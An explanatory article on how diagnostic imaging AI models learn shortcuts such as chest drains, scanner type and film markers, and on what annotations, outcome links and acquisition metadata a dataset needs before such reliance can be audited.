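# Datasets for auditing what diagnostic AI models rely on: linking annotations, outcomes and acquisition metadata

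## What is a shortcut in a diagnostic model, and why do ordinary test sets miss it?

A diagnostic AI model is a computer program that uses patient data, most often a medical image, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers supply many past images with recorded diagnoses, and an algorithm finds patterns in the pixels that go with the diagnosis, so developers do not write the model's rules themselves. Some of these patterns are signs of disease, such as a fracture line or a clouded patch of lung. Others come from things that merely correlate with disease in the hospitals that supplied the images, such as a chest drain, the make of scanner, or the letter a technician places in the corner of the film to mark left or right. A model may score very well by using the letter alone. Researchers can check for this with an audit, which tests what a model's output depends on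 rather than how often it is right, and which requires more data than images and diagnoses.

### How developers train and score a model

Most image models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each training image has a reference label, the answer developers score the model against, which may be a radiologist's opinion, a laboratory result or a later event. The network converts the pixels into a score between 0 and 1, an error function measures how far that score is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the step with the next batch of images. Nothing in this procedure refers to anatomy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of training picks up any feature that is enough to separate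 the classes in the data at hand.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Both depend on the cutoff score the developers choose, so papers usually also report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a cutoff. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

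### Why a random test split rewards shortcuts

Developers know that a network can memorise its training images, so they hold some images back for testing. They normally do this by splitting a single collection in two at random, which catches memorisation but not a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection.

Some invented figures make this clear. Suppose that 80% of the pneumonia patients in a hospital's archive were too ill to leave the ward and had their X-ray from a portable machine, against 20% of the patients without pneumonia. A model that detects the portable machine and nothing else then has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%. Its AUC follows from a short formula. If a share p of diseased patients and a share q of healthy patients have the feature, and ties count as half, then

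AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

which here gives 0.80. A random split leaves p and q the same in both parts, apart from sampling noise, so the test set rewards the model just as much as the training set did. At a hospital that uses one machine for everybody, p equals q and the AUC falls to 0.5. Collecting more images from the first hospital would not help, since a bigger archive only fixes the same p and q more precisely.

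In a toy example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when location no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test (shape, location, or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which one the network was using.

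A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but is not a sign of the disease, so it may stop being useful elsewhere. A clinically valid signal is a feature that clinicians accept as evidence of the disease itself. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule rather than the feature, and they identify such rules by their failure on data that differ systematically from the training set. This test works for their toy example of classifying stars and moons, but a medical shortcut may still predict the label at another hospital, which makes it much harder to detect.

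### Two older demonstrations

In a study published in 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on a deliberately implausible task, predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or whether they avoided beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. ZME Science reported 63% accuracy for beans and 73% for beer, but the study's abstract gives these figures as AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not the percentage it classifies correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the models did moderately well and clearly better than chance. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quoted the researchers as saying that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

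According to ZME Science, the same networks could also recover the patient's sex (98.7%), the clinic that took the image (98.2%) and the patient's race (92.1%). Eating and drinking habits plausibly differ by all three, so a model could use them to predict bean eating indirectly from a knee X-ray. The team tried to prevent this, with only marginal success, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill said there that a model prevented from learning one of these elements would learn another it had previously ignored. An audit that clears a model of one suspected shortcut therefore leaves the others untested.

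In 2020, many groups announced models that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this type to see what they relied on, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They used two datasets. Dataset I was assembled in the way that was common at the time. Its positive cases came from an online collection of 408 radiographs, gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negative cases came from an archive of 112,120 radiographs at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, even the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative cases from two collections in the same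 Spanish region, Valencia.

Models trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. The metric was AUC, so this most naturally means a loss of about half the margin over guessing. Models trained on the supposedly cleaner Dataset II also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on Dataset I. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when a Spanish radiograph counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, which weakens the objection that the two datasets merely defined the disease differently.

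To find out which features mattered, the researchers used saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most affect the output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left–right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive radiograph and a negative one. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

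The drop on external data was thus a real warning, but the authors also argue that a model could pass such a test for the wrong reasons. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, about as reliably in a new dataset as in the old one. If men make up a larger share of the positive cases in both datasets, a model that detects sex scores higher in both, and the external AUC includes that gain. Patient positioning carried over between Dataset I and Dataset II in the same way. The authors therefore conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is a rough estimate, because they measured the half that was lost but not how much of the rest depended on sex, beam direction or positioning. Even without that estimate, poor external results are strong evidence of a shortcut, while good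 ones show only that whatever the model uses is present in both datasets.

DeGrave and colleagues recommend checking for shortcuts with explanation methods such as saliency maps, but these methods also have limits. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the knee models' saliency maps spurious. A saliency map also shows only a location, so someone still has to establish which feature the model uses there. The glaucoma experiments in *Mask of Truth*, a study that blanked out parts of medical images, showed that a model may use the correct region of the eye without using the correct feature.

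Later work has narrowed the COVID-19 finding somewhat. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that detect particular image properties. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection evidently helps, although a clean result on sharpness and contrast doesn't rule out shortcuts based on age or positioning. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every participating institution should contribute both positive and negative cases.

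The November 2024 review *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The risk has since grown with the spread of large pre-trained models. Developers adapt these models to many diagnostic tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that a shortcut in the shared model can pass into all of them.

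### Who decides that a feature is not valid?

A left–right marker is an easy case, because nobody thinks the lettering is evidence of pneumonia. Other features are contested. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, list chest tubes and the markings of portable scanners as spurious features, and add that models may also use age, sex and race as shortcuts. Yet patients with chest tubes are more likely to have a lung problem, patients who need a portable scanner are usually sicker, and many diseases become more common with age. Doctors take such facts into account every day, so it isn't obvious that a model should ignore them.

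*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of predicting a fracture. A model with only the X-ray reached an AUC of 0.78. A model that instead used hospital records, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89. Combining the X-ray, the patient's details and the hospital records gave an AUC of 0.91. If the only aim is to predict who has a fracture, discarding the hospital records seems unreasonable.

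One objection to such a model is that it repeats what clinicians already know. If a doctor marks an order "priority" because she suspects a fracture, a model that uses the priority flag returns her suspicion as if it were a finding. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using demographic details, admission data and first-day charges, which record what clinicians ordered but not the test results. These models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model with access to full medical records. For readmission within 30 days, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77. This suggests that much of the full-record model's performance can be matched using patient demographics, admission data and clinicians' orders, without test results. The comparison is loose, however,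 because the published model came from different hospitals, and it concerns prognosis rather than diagnosis.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues still suggest a use for such models, which is to compare one with a model that reads the scan itself, so that a disagreement between the two prompts a second look at the patient. But they worry that these models depend on clinicians' behaviour. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out, while a model that responds to the order continues to give a high risk. A change in who gets the test, or in which wards use portable scanners, would also change what the feature indicates, even if the disease stayed the same.

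Double counting is another problem. A radiologist who knows that the patient is 85 and has just fallen will add that knowledge to the model's output, unaware that the output may already include it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that combined the image model's prediction with the patient's details as though the two were independent. It reached an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, and 0.84 is still better than the 0.79 achieved with the patient's details alone, so the experiment can also be cited in support of using these features. But AUC measures only ranking, so it would not detect that a radiologist who ranks patients correctly is far too sure of the diagnosis.

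Age is perhaps the hardest case. In an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that inferring COVID-19 from a patient's age is "not wrong per se", but objected that the association is unexpected and not transparent, so the doctor does not know what the output rests on. How strongly a model encodes age also depends on how its training data were assembled. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, the researchers removed selected cases from a chest X-ray dataset until patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 11.2 years older than those without, up from about three years. Models trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly, though the biology of the disease had not changed.

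Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. Of 287 papers, only 12 relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The others used the term for features that fail to generalise (126 papers), are irrelevant to the task (104), do harm (80) or are not what a human would use (53), with some papers in more than one group. These standards can conflict. Age would often meet the generalisation and human-use standards, since doctors everywhere consider it, but relying on it could still do harm if a model misses disease in the young. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user expects.

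Whether a model relies on a feature can be tested. Badgeley and colleagues did this for their fracture model by choosing test patients so that those with and without fractures were alike in other respects. Balancing age and sex barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.78 to 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they also balanced further patient details, including recent falls and pain, and to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they balanced the hospital records as well. The model had therefore depended on these variables, but a clinician has to judge whether that was wrong for a particular use. A visible trace of frailty might be fair evidence for deciding which unread X-rays should be read first, but not for giving a second opinion on whether a bone is broken.

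The empirical work needs three kinds of record besides the image and its label. Independent annotations are marks or labels from people who saw neither the model's output nor the source of the reference label. They establish which signs of disease and which suspected shortcuts are visible in each image. Outcome linkage connects an examination to what later happened to the patient, such as a biopsy result, a registered cancer or death, which provides an answer that doesn't depend on someone's reading of the same image. Acquisition metadata records how, where and with what equipment an image was made, so an auditor can compare diseased and healthy patients whose images came from the same machine in the same hospital.

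## What must a dataset contain before reliance can be tested?

To test for reliance, an auditor compares patients who differ in the suspected shortcut but are alike in everything else that could change the model's output. To identify those other factors, the auditor needs an account of how the images and labels came about, which a causal diagram provides. An arrow from A to B in the diagram means that forcing A to change would change the chance of B, with all else held constant. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) contains a general diagram of imaging workflows for researchers to adapt. The version below concerns pneumothorax, which is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out.

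### A causal diagram for one chest X-ray

The diagram starts with the disease itself, here a pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. One arrow runs from the disease to its visible signs, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Another runs to the drain that doctors use to treat it. The acquisition process covers the hospital, the machine, the patient's position and the settings. The disease affects this process, since very ill patients have their X-rays in bed. The process in turn affects the signs, since air collects at the front of the chest when a patient lies flat, which makes the lung edge harder to see. The recorded label may depend on the disease, the signs or even the drain, according to who supplied it. The model's output comes last and depends only on the pixels, which contain the signs, the drain and traces of the acquisition process.

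The auditor wants to know whether the drain itself affects the model's output. A correlation between the two doesn't show this, because the disease leads to both the drain and the signs of disease. A model that responds only to those signs will still give patients with drains higher scores on average.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give a formal condition for a dataset that offers no shortcut. They divide the image into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that come from some other attribute, such as the patient's sex or the scanner. With Y as the recorded label, the condition is

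P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

This condition means that once the signs of disease are known, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label. When the condition fails, training favours a model that uses X_A. An audit tests the corresponding condition for the model's output by checking whether the score still varies with the drain among patients with the same disease, signs and acquisition.

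A feature can only influence the output if the network can detect it in the image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained networks to predict patients' attributes, and the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They also relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. Models trained on these labels lost accuracy significantly only where the group was easy to detect, with an AUC above 0.9. A drain is usually plain to see, so a network can detect it easily.

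### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 show a pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 400 of those 500 and in 190 of the other 9,500. Model A flags every image with a drain and no others. Model B ignores drains and flags 80% of the images with a pneumothorax and 2% of the rest.

| Images | Number | Model A flags | Model B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 400 | 320 |
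| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 190 | 190 | 4 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 9,310 | 0 | 186 |
| All | 10,000 | 590 | 590 |

On the ordinary test set, both models have the same sensitivity of 80%, specificity of 98% and AUC of 1/2 + (0.80 − 0.02)/2 = 0.89. But among the 9,410 images without a drain, model A gives every image the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, while model B's is still 0.89.

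The overall AUC hides the difference because it includes very few pairs in which relying on the drain gives the wrong ranking. Pairing each of the 500 pneumothorax images with each of the 9,500 images without one gives 4.75 million pairs. In 78% of these, only the pneumothorax patient has a drain, so model A ranks them correctly. In 21%, the two patients have the same drain status, so model A scores a tie. In only 19,000 pairs, or 0.4%, does the patient without a pneumothorax have a drain while the pneumothorax patient has none. Model A ranks all of these pairs wrongly, but they are too few to lower its AUC much.

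The discordant cases are the 100 pneumothoraces without a drain and the 190 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Model A has an AUC of 0 on these cases and 1 on the rest. Real networks can come close to this. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) deliberately trained a standard network on data where drains and pneumothorax mostly went together, and measured AUCs of 0.226 on discordant cases and 0.995 on the rest.

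Balancing the test set so that the shortcut no longer predicts the disease may not reveal reliance on it, because a single average still mixes cases where the shortcut helps with cases where it hurts. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in data where 95% of the images followed a link between fluid and the patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.79 on both the original test set and a balanced one, and fell to 0.46 only when they reversed the link. Separate scores for each combination of fluid and sex would have exposed the problem without the reversal.

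### What stays confounded when a record is missing

The four-cell table requires the drains to be labelled. Without those labels, an auditor may blame the wrong variable. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax model's performance differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the sexes for drains. An auditor with data on sex but not on drains would have concluded that the model relied on sex.

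The dataset must contain annotations of the signs of disease as well as the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. Suppose a model ignores drains and finds 90% of large pneumothoraces and 50% of small ones. If 80% of the drained cases are large, compared with 30% of the drain-free cases, its sensitivity is 82% with a drain and 62% without. The 20-point gap looks like reliance on drains but comes entirely from size. Independent annotation of the signs lets the auditor compare pneumothoraces of similar size, which closes the path from disease through signs to output.

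Outcome linkage concerns what causes the label. To determine this, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The edit would not change a laboratory result, because the disease causes that result, but it would change a radiologist's reading, because the reading is based on the image. A model trained on such readings learns to reproduce the radiologist's judgement. Labels from written reports are ambiguous because the radiologist may also have known about blood tests or other results.

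If radiologists label the same image that the model is tested on, their errors can make a model that relies on a shortcut look more accurate. Suppose they overlook 40 of the 100 pneumothoraces without drains, and the dataset lists those cases as healthy. Then 400 of the 460 recorded pneumothoraces have drains, and model A's AUC rises from 0.89 to 0.92 although the model hasn't changed. Every overlooked pneumothorax that model B finds counts as a false alarm. A same-day CT scan shows the air much more reliably and would correct both errors.

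The source of the label also determines whether an auditor can validly compare patients who share a label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison when the label stands for a cause of the image, but not when it is an effect of the image. The paper uses death as its example. If injuries and disease can each kill, then among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, even if the two are unrelated in the population. Death is then a collider, which is the statistical term for a common effect. A pneumothorax label is also a collider if radiologists assign it when they notice either a lung edge or a drain. Among the patients they label positive, those without drains will tend to have clearer signs of pneumothorax. This raises the model's sensitivity in the group where reliance on drains should lower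 it.

A dataset needs acquisition metadata because patients with drains are often in wards that use portable machines. A model that scores portable images higher will score these patients higher even if it doesn't respond to the tube. If the dataset records which machine took each image, an auditor can compare patients with and without drains who were imaged on the same machine. Without that record, an audit can show that the model relies on something that accompanies drains, but can't identify what it is.

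The images and labels alone are not enough to establish any of these arrows. Jones and colleagues describe pairs of datasets that look the same statistically but need opposite treatment. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease in brain scans because it is a real risk factor, whereas race may predict biopsy results in skin images because some groups have less access to a dermatologist. In both cases, the data show one group with more disease. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) likewise argues that images alone contain too little information to identify causal links, and that the necessary metadata is often lacking. A dataset therefore needs to include a written account of how staff collected and labelled the images.

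That account must include how patients entered the dataset, since selection can reverse a correlation. In the full 10,000 images, 68% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 1% of those without. Suppose a curator keeps only images with a pneumothorax, a drain or both, which removes 9,310 images. Every remaining patient without a drain now has a pneumothorax, compared with 68% of those with one, so drains are negatively correlated with pneumothorax. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that this sort of selection bias can invalidate both subgroup comparisons and tests of conditional independence unless the analyst states how the selection worked.

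### How many discordant cases are enough?

Models A and B are extremes, and a real model probably uses both the signs and the drain. The audit then has to measure its sensitivity among drain-free pneumothoraces precisely enough to detect a moderate loss. For a sensitivity p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With the 100 drain-free cases in the example and a sensitivity near 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points requires 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 323 cases. Since only one image in 100 is a drain-free pneumothorax, the auditor would need about 32,300 images.

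The comparison with drained patients is even less precise. If the model finds 80% of the 400 drained cases and 70% of the 100 drain-free ones, the gap is 10 points with a margin of ±9.8, barely distinguishable from zero. Doubling the drained cases to 800 only reduces the margin to ±9.4, while doubling the drain-free cases to 200 reduces it to ±7.5. Adding another 50,000 healthy images without drains wouldn't change the margin, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the disease. Most of the uncertainty in a comparison comes from its smallest group, so a dataset's total size is a poor guide to whether it can support an audit.

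A small sample is enough to detect a gross failure. Kina and Petersen's test set had 100 images, 25 in each of the four cells. With 25 cases, a sensitivity near 70% would have a margin of error of about ±18 points. A sample this size is too small to detect a 10-point gap but large enough to detect a drop in a model's AUC from 0.995 to 0.226.

Each further variable the auditor holds fixed divides the cases again. If 30 of the 100 drain-free pneumothoraces are large and 70 are small, the margins of error for the model described earlier are about ±11 points for the large ones and ±12 for the small ones. Splitting those groups by machine and hospital would soon leave only a handful of cases in each.

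One remedy is to search for discordant cases and include more of them than would occur naturally. This doesn't distort sensitivity within a cell if selection is independent of the model's output and of how easy the case is. It does distort any figure for the whole dataset, so the curator has to record each image's chance of inclusion to allow reweighting.

Pooling data from several hospitals also adds cases, but Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (*In the Picture*, 2025) caution that merging sources can create shortcuts. If one hospital supplies most of the drain-free pneumothoraces, a model may rely on image features that identify that hospital.

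### Why patients and not images are the unit

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not. A patient with a drain may have an X-ray every morning for a week, and a model that misses the pneumothorax on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday. Müller and Berens's original test set had 2,183 images from 827 patients.

For m images per patient and a correlation r between the model's results on images of the same patient, the effective number of cases is about

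n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 100 drain-free images came from 40 patients (an average of 2.5 each) and r were 0.6, they would be about as informative as 53 independent cases, and the margin would be ±12 points instead of ±9. Repeated images are also a problem if one patient appears in both training and test data, because the model may have memorised that patient's anatomy. Müller and Berens avoided this by assigning all of a patient's images to either the training or the test data.

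Kina and Petersen kept one image per patient, preferring pneumothorax and discordant images. This is simple and makes the cases independent, but it discards useful images. A patient's first X-ray may show a pneumothorax before the drain goes in, a second may show both, and a third may show the drain after the lung has re-expanded. The first and third are discordant cases. An auditor who keeps all three can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole patients, which keeps each patient's images together.

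### What happens when a cell is empty

If the hospital's staff insert a drain before any X-ray reaches the archive, the archive will contain no drain-free pneumothoraces. Sensitivity in that cell is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. On every pneumothorax in the archive, a model that requires both a lung edge and a drain before it flags an image would perform the same as one that requires only the lung edge. More images from the same hospital would never distinguish the two models. DeGrave and colleagues' worst-case COVID-19 dataset had no discordant cases of either kind.

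Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this. A regression that includes drains will still produce an estimate for the empty cell, but it does so by assuming that the pattern in the other three cells holds there, and only the missing cases could show whether it does. Castro and colleagues make the equivalent point about training, that a model's performance isn't guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from its training data.

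Cells with only a few cases are hardly more useful than empty ones. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the curve as very uncertain for one subgroup of PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, which had only four pneumothorax cases. If a model found three of four such cases, an exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 19% to 99%.

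The auditor can look for the missing cases at a hospital with different habits, or among earlier X-rays of the same patients. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) proposes using edited images when no unbiased test set exists, which requires assuming that there is no unrecorded common cause. If none of these options is possible, the auditor should report that the audit could not test reliance on drains, rather than that it found none.

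### The minimum fields

Castro and colleagues list the background information that matters for a causal account of an imaging dataset, including the annotation method, the selection of subjects and the acquisition conditions. The table below adapts their list to an audit and adds what the drain example requires. Each mark needs at least three values (present, absent and not assessed), because clinical reports often don't mention absent findings, and a blank is not evidence that there was no drain. The marks also need a date and a version number. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that researchers often discover shortcuts and add annotations after a dataset's release, and that the original documentation may never mention them.

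| Field | Place in the diagram | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, with the model's output and version | Output | Nobody can rerun the model or repeat the audit |
| Patient code, and date and time of the image | Links images of one chest | Repeats pass for independent cases, and X-rays before and after treatment get mixed up |
| Recorded label, its source, and what the labeller knew | Arrows into the label | The label may already contain the shortcut |
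| Visible signs, with size and position, from independent readers | Disease to signs | Small or faint disease looks like reliance |
| Each suspected shortcut; for devices, also the type | Shortcut to output | Discordant cases can't be counted, and other tubes pass for drains |
| Later or separate test result, its date, and who received the test | Disease to label | The auditor can't tell a model's errors from a reader's |
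| Hospital, machine, portable or fixed, patient position and settings | Acquisition to signs and output | A machine effect passes for a drain effect |
| Age, sex, ward and reason for the examination | Common causes of disease, drain and acquisition | Differences between patients pass for reliance |
| Inclusion rule and each image's chance of inclusion | Selection into the dataset | Selection can create or reverse a correlation |
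| Use of the patient's images in training | Training data to output | Memorised patients inflate the score |

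## What do independent annotations add?

Two rows of the table above, the visible signs of disease and the suspected shortcuts, have to come from people looking at images. Hospital archives hold written reports but seldom contain either of these in a usable form. For most large public X-ray collections, curators used software to turn such reports into labels.

### What can each kind of mark test?

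The simplest annotation is a finding for the whole image, such as "pneumothorax: present". An auditor can use it to check the reference label, and a more detailed finding can show which patients a model misses. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used detailed findings this way on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The researchers call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled subgroups, so a good average can hide a poor result in one of them.

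An outline or box around the lesion adds its position and size, which the auditor needs for comparisons like the earlier one between large and small pneumothoraces. Tracing an outline also checks the label, because the reader has to find the lesion first. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases its main result on report-derived labels and therefore repeats it on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which a radiologist traced each pneumothorax.

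Annotations of suspected shortcuts record features such as a drain, a ruler beside a mole, or lettering at the edge of a film. An auditor needs these annotations to count discordant cases, but they help only with features that someone already suspects.

An eye tracker can also record where a reader looked and for how long. This separates a lesion the reader never looked at from one they looked at and dismissed. Gaze is weaker evidence of what the reader relied on, because radiologists look at a drain to check its position whether or not they are thinking about pneumothorax.

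### What makes an annotation independent?

A reader who sees the radiology report will tend to find what it mentions. If she knows that the patient later developed cancer, she will look harder for a tumour, and if she sees the model's output, she may defer to it. The annotation then partly repeats the record it is supposed to check, so readers should annotate the images without seeing the report, the outcome or the model's output.

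Blinding also takes away information that radiologists normally use. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* limited this problem by choosing findings for which the X-ray alone is an important first test, such as pneumothorax and fractures. Pneumonia would be a worse choice because doctors also need symptoms and other results to diagnose it. Blinded radiologists can also still see a drain in the image, which gives them good reason to suspect a pneumothorax and may lead them to trace a faint lung edge they would otherwise have overlooked.

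One reader is not enough, because radiologists disagree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which two readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two readers who each call 5% of images positive at random will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is zero.

When readers disagree, the curators can take a majority vote or have a panel settle the case (adjudication). Google Research used panels of radiologists for its evaluation images, but many datasets lack the resources for this. In *A novel abnormality annotation database for COVID-19 affected frontal lung X-rays*, six radiologists boxed both abnormalities and devices in 1,749 images, but only one radiologist read each image. According to the paper, several readers per image would have been ideal, but the pandemic left no time. A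 dataset that has several readings of an image should keep them all. If a model's misses are mostly images on which the readers disagreed, it more likely missed them because the disease was faint than because a shortcut it relies on was absent.

### How far do report labels differ from readers' labels?

A radiology report is not an independent annotation, because its writer knew why the doctor ordered the X-ray, had often seen the patient's earlier films, and wrote down what mattered for treatment. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 studies from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing reports or histories, and their majority vote was the reference label. Another radiologist labelled the same studies from the summary section of the report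 alone. Agreement between the two sets of labels, averaged over eight categories, was a kappa of 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how uncertain findings were counted.

A radiologist then reviewed the disagreements. Intensive-care reports often leave out an enlarged heart because it isn't noteworthy in that setting, and the image readers marked an enlarged heart in 101 studies whose report label was negative. The opposite disagreement, a positive report label with a negative image label, came from phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema". The report writer was comparing the film with an earlier one, and the remaining fluid was too slight to identify from a single image. Some of the disagreement arose because the study instructed the report reader to leave a general category blank if a more specific one applied. Agreement was highest for support devices such as tubes, at 0.74.

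In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists review 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. For pneumothorax in CheXpert, agreement was below 40%, but with only 20 images the margin of error is about ±21 points. The radiologists saw the existing labels and were asked to accept or reject them, which probably raised agreement. They disagreed with each other about the label on 20.0% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 19.2% of the CheXpert images. Rafferty and Rajan also show a report that found no sign of pneumonia but was recorded as positive by the labelling software, apparently because it contains the word "pneumonia".

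On the broader question of whether an X-ray is normal, how well report labels agree with independent annotations seems to vary between collections. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports a kappa of 0.94 between report labels and an expert consensus. But in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), image readers found nothing wrong in 194 of 1,000 studies whose reports counted as abnormal.

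The source of the labels also affects what a model learns. Health Imaging described an experiment in which four radiologists relabelled a large public collection for pneumothorax. Networks trained on the new labels outperformed those trained on the report labels, especially on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore.

### The chest-drain case

That public collection was ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. It has no drain labels of its own. Seah and colleagues (2021) write that drains and pneumothorax are strongly correlated in many chest X-ray training sets, and that these sets lack explicit labels to tell the two apart.

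Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem when a radiologist reviewed the false alarms and misses of a network trained on ChestX-ray14. Pneumothoraces without a drain were very common among the misses. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain are mostly untreated, and they are the ones a detector is most needed to find.

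The researchers also tried to find the subgroup automatically by clustering images according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate known subgroups in a collection of limb X-rays, so it can't reliably replace a human reader.

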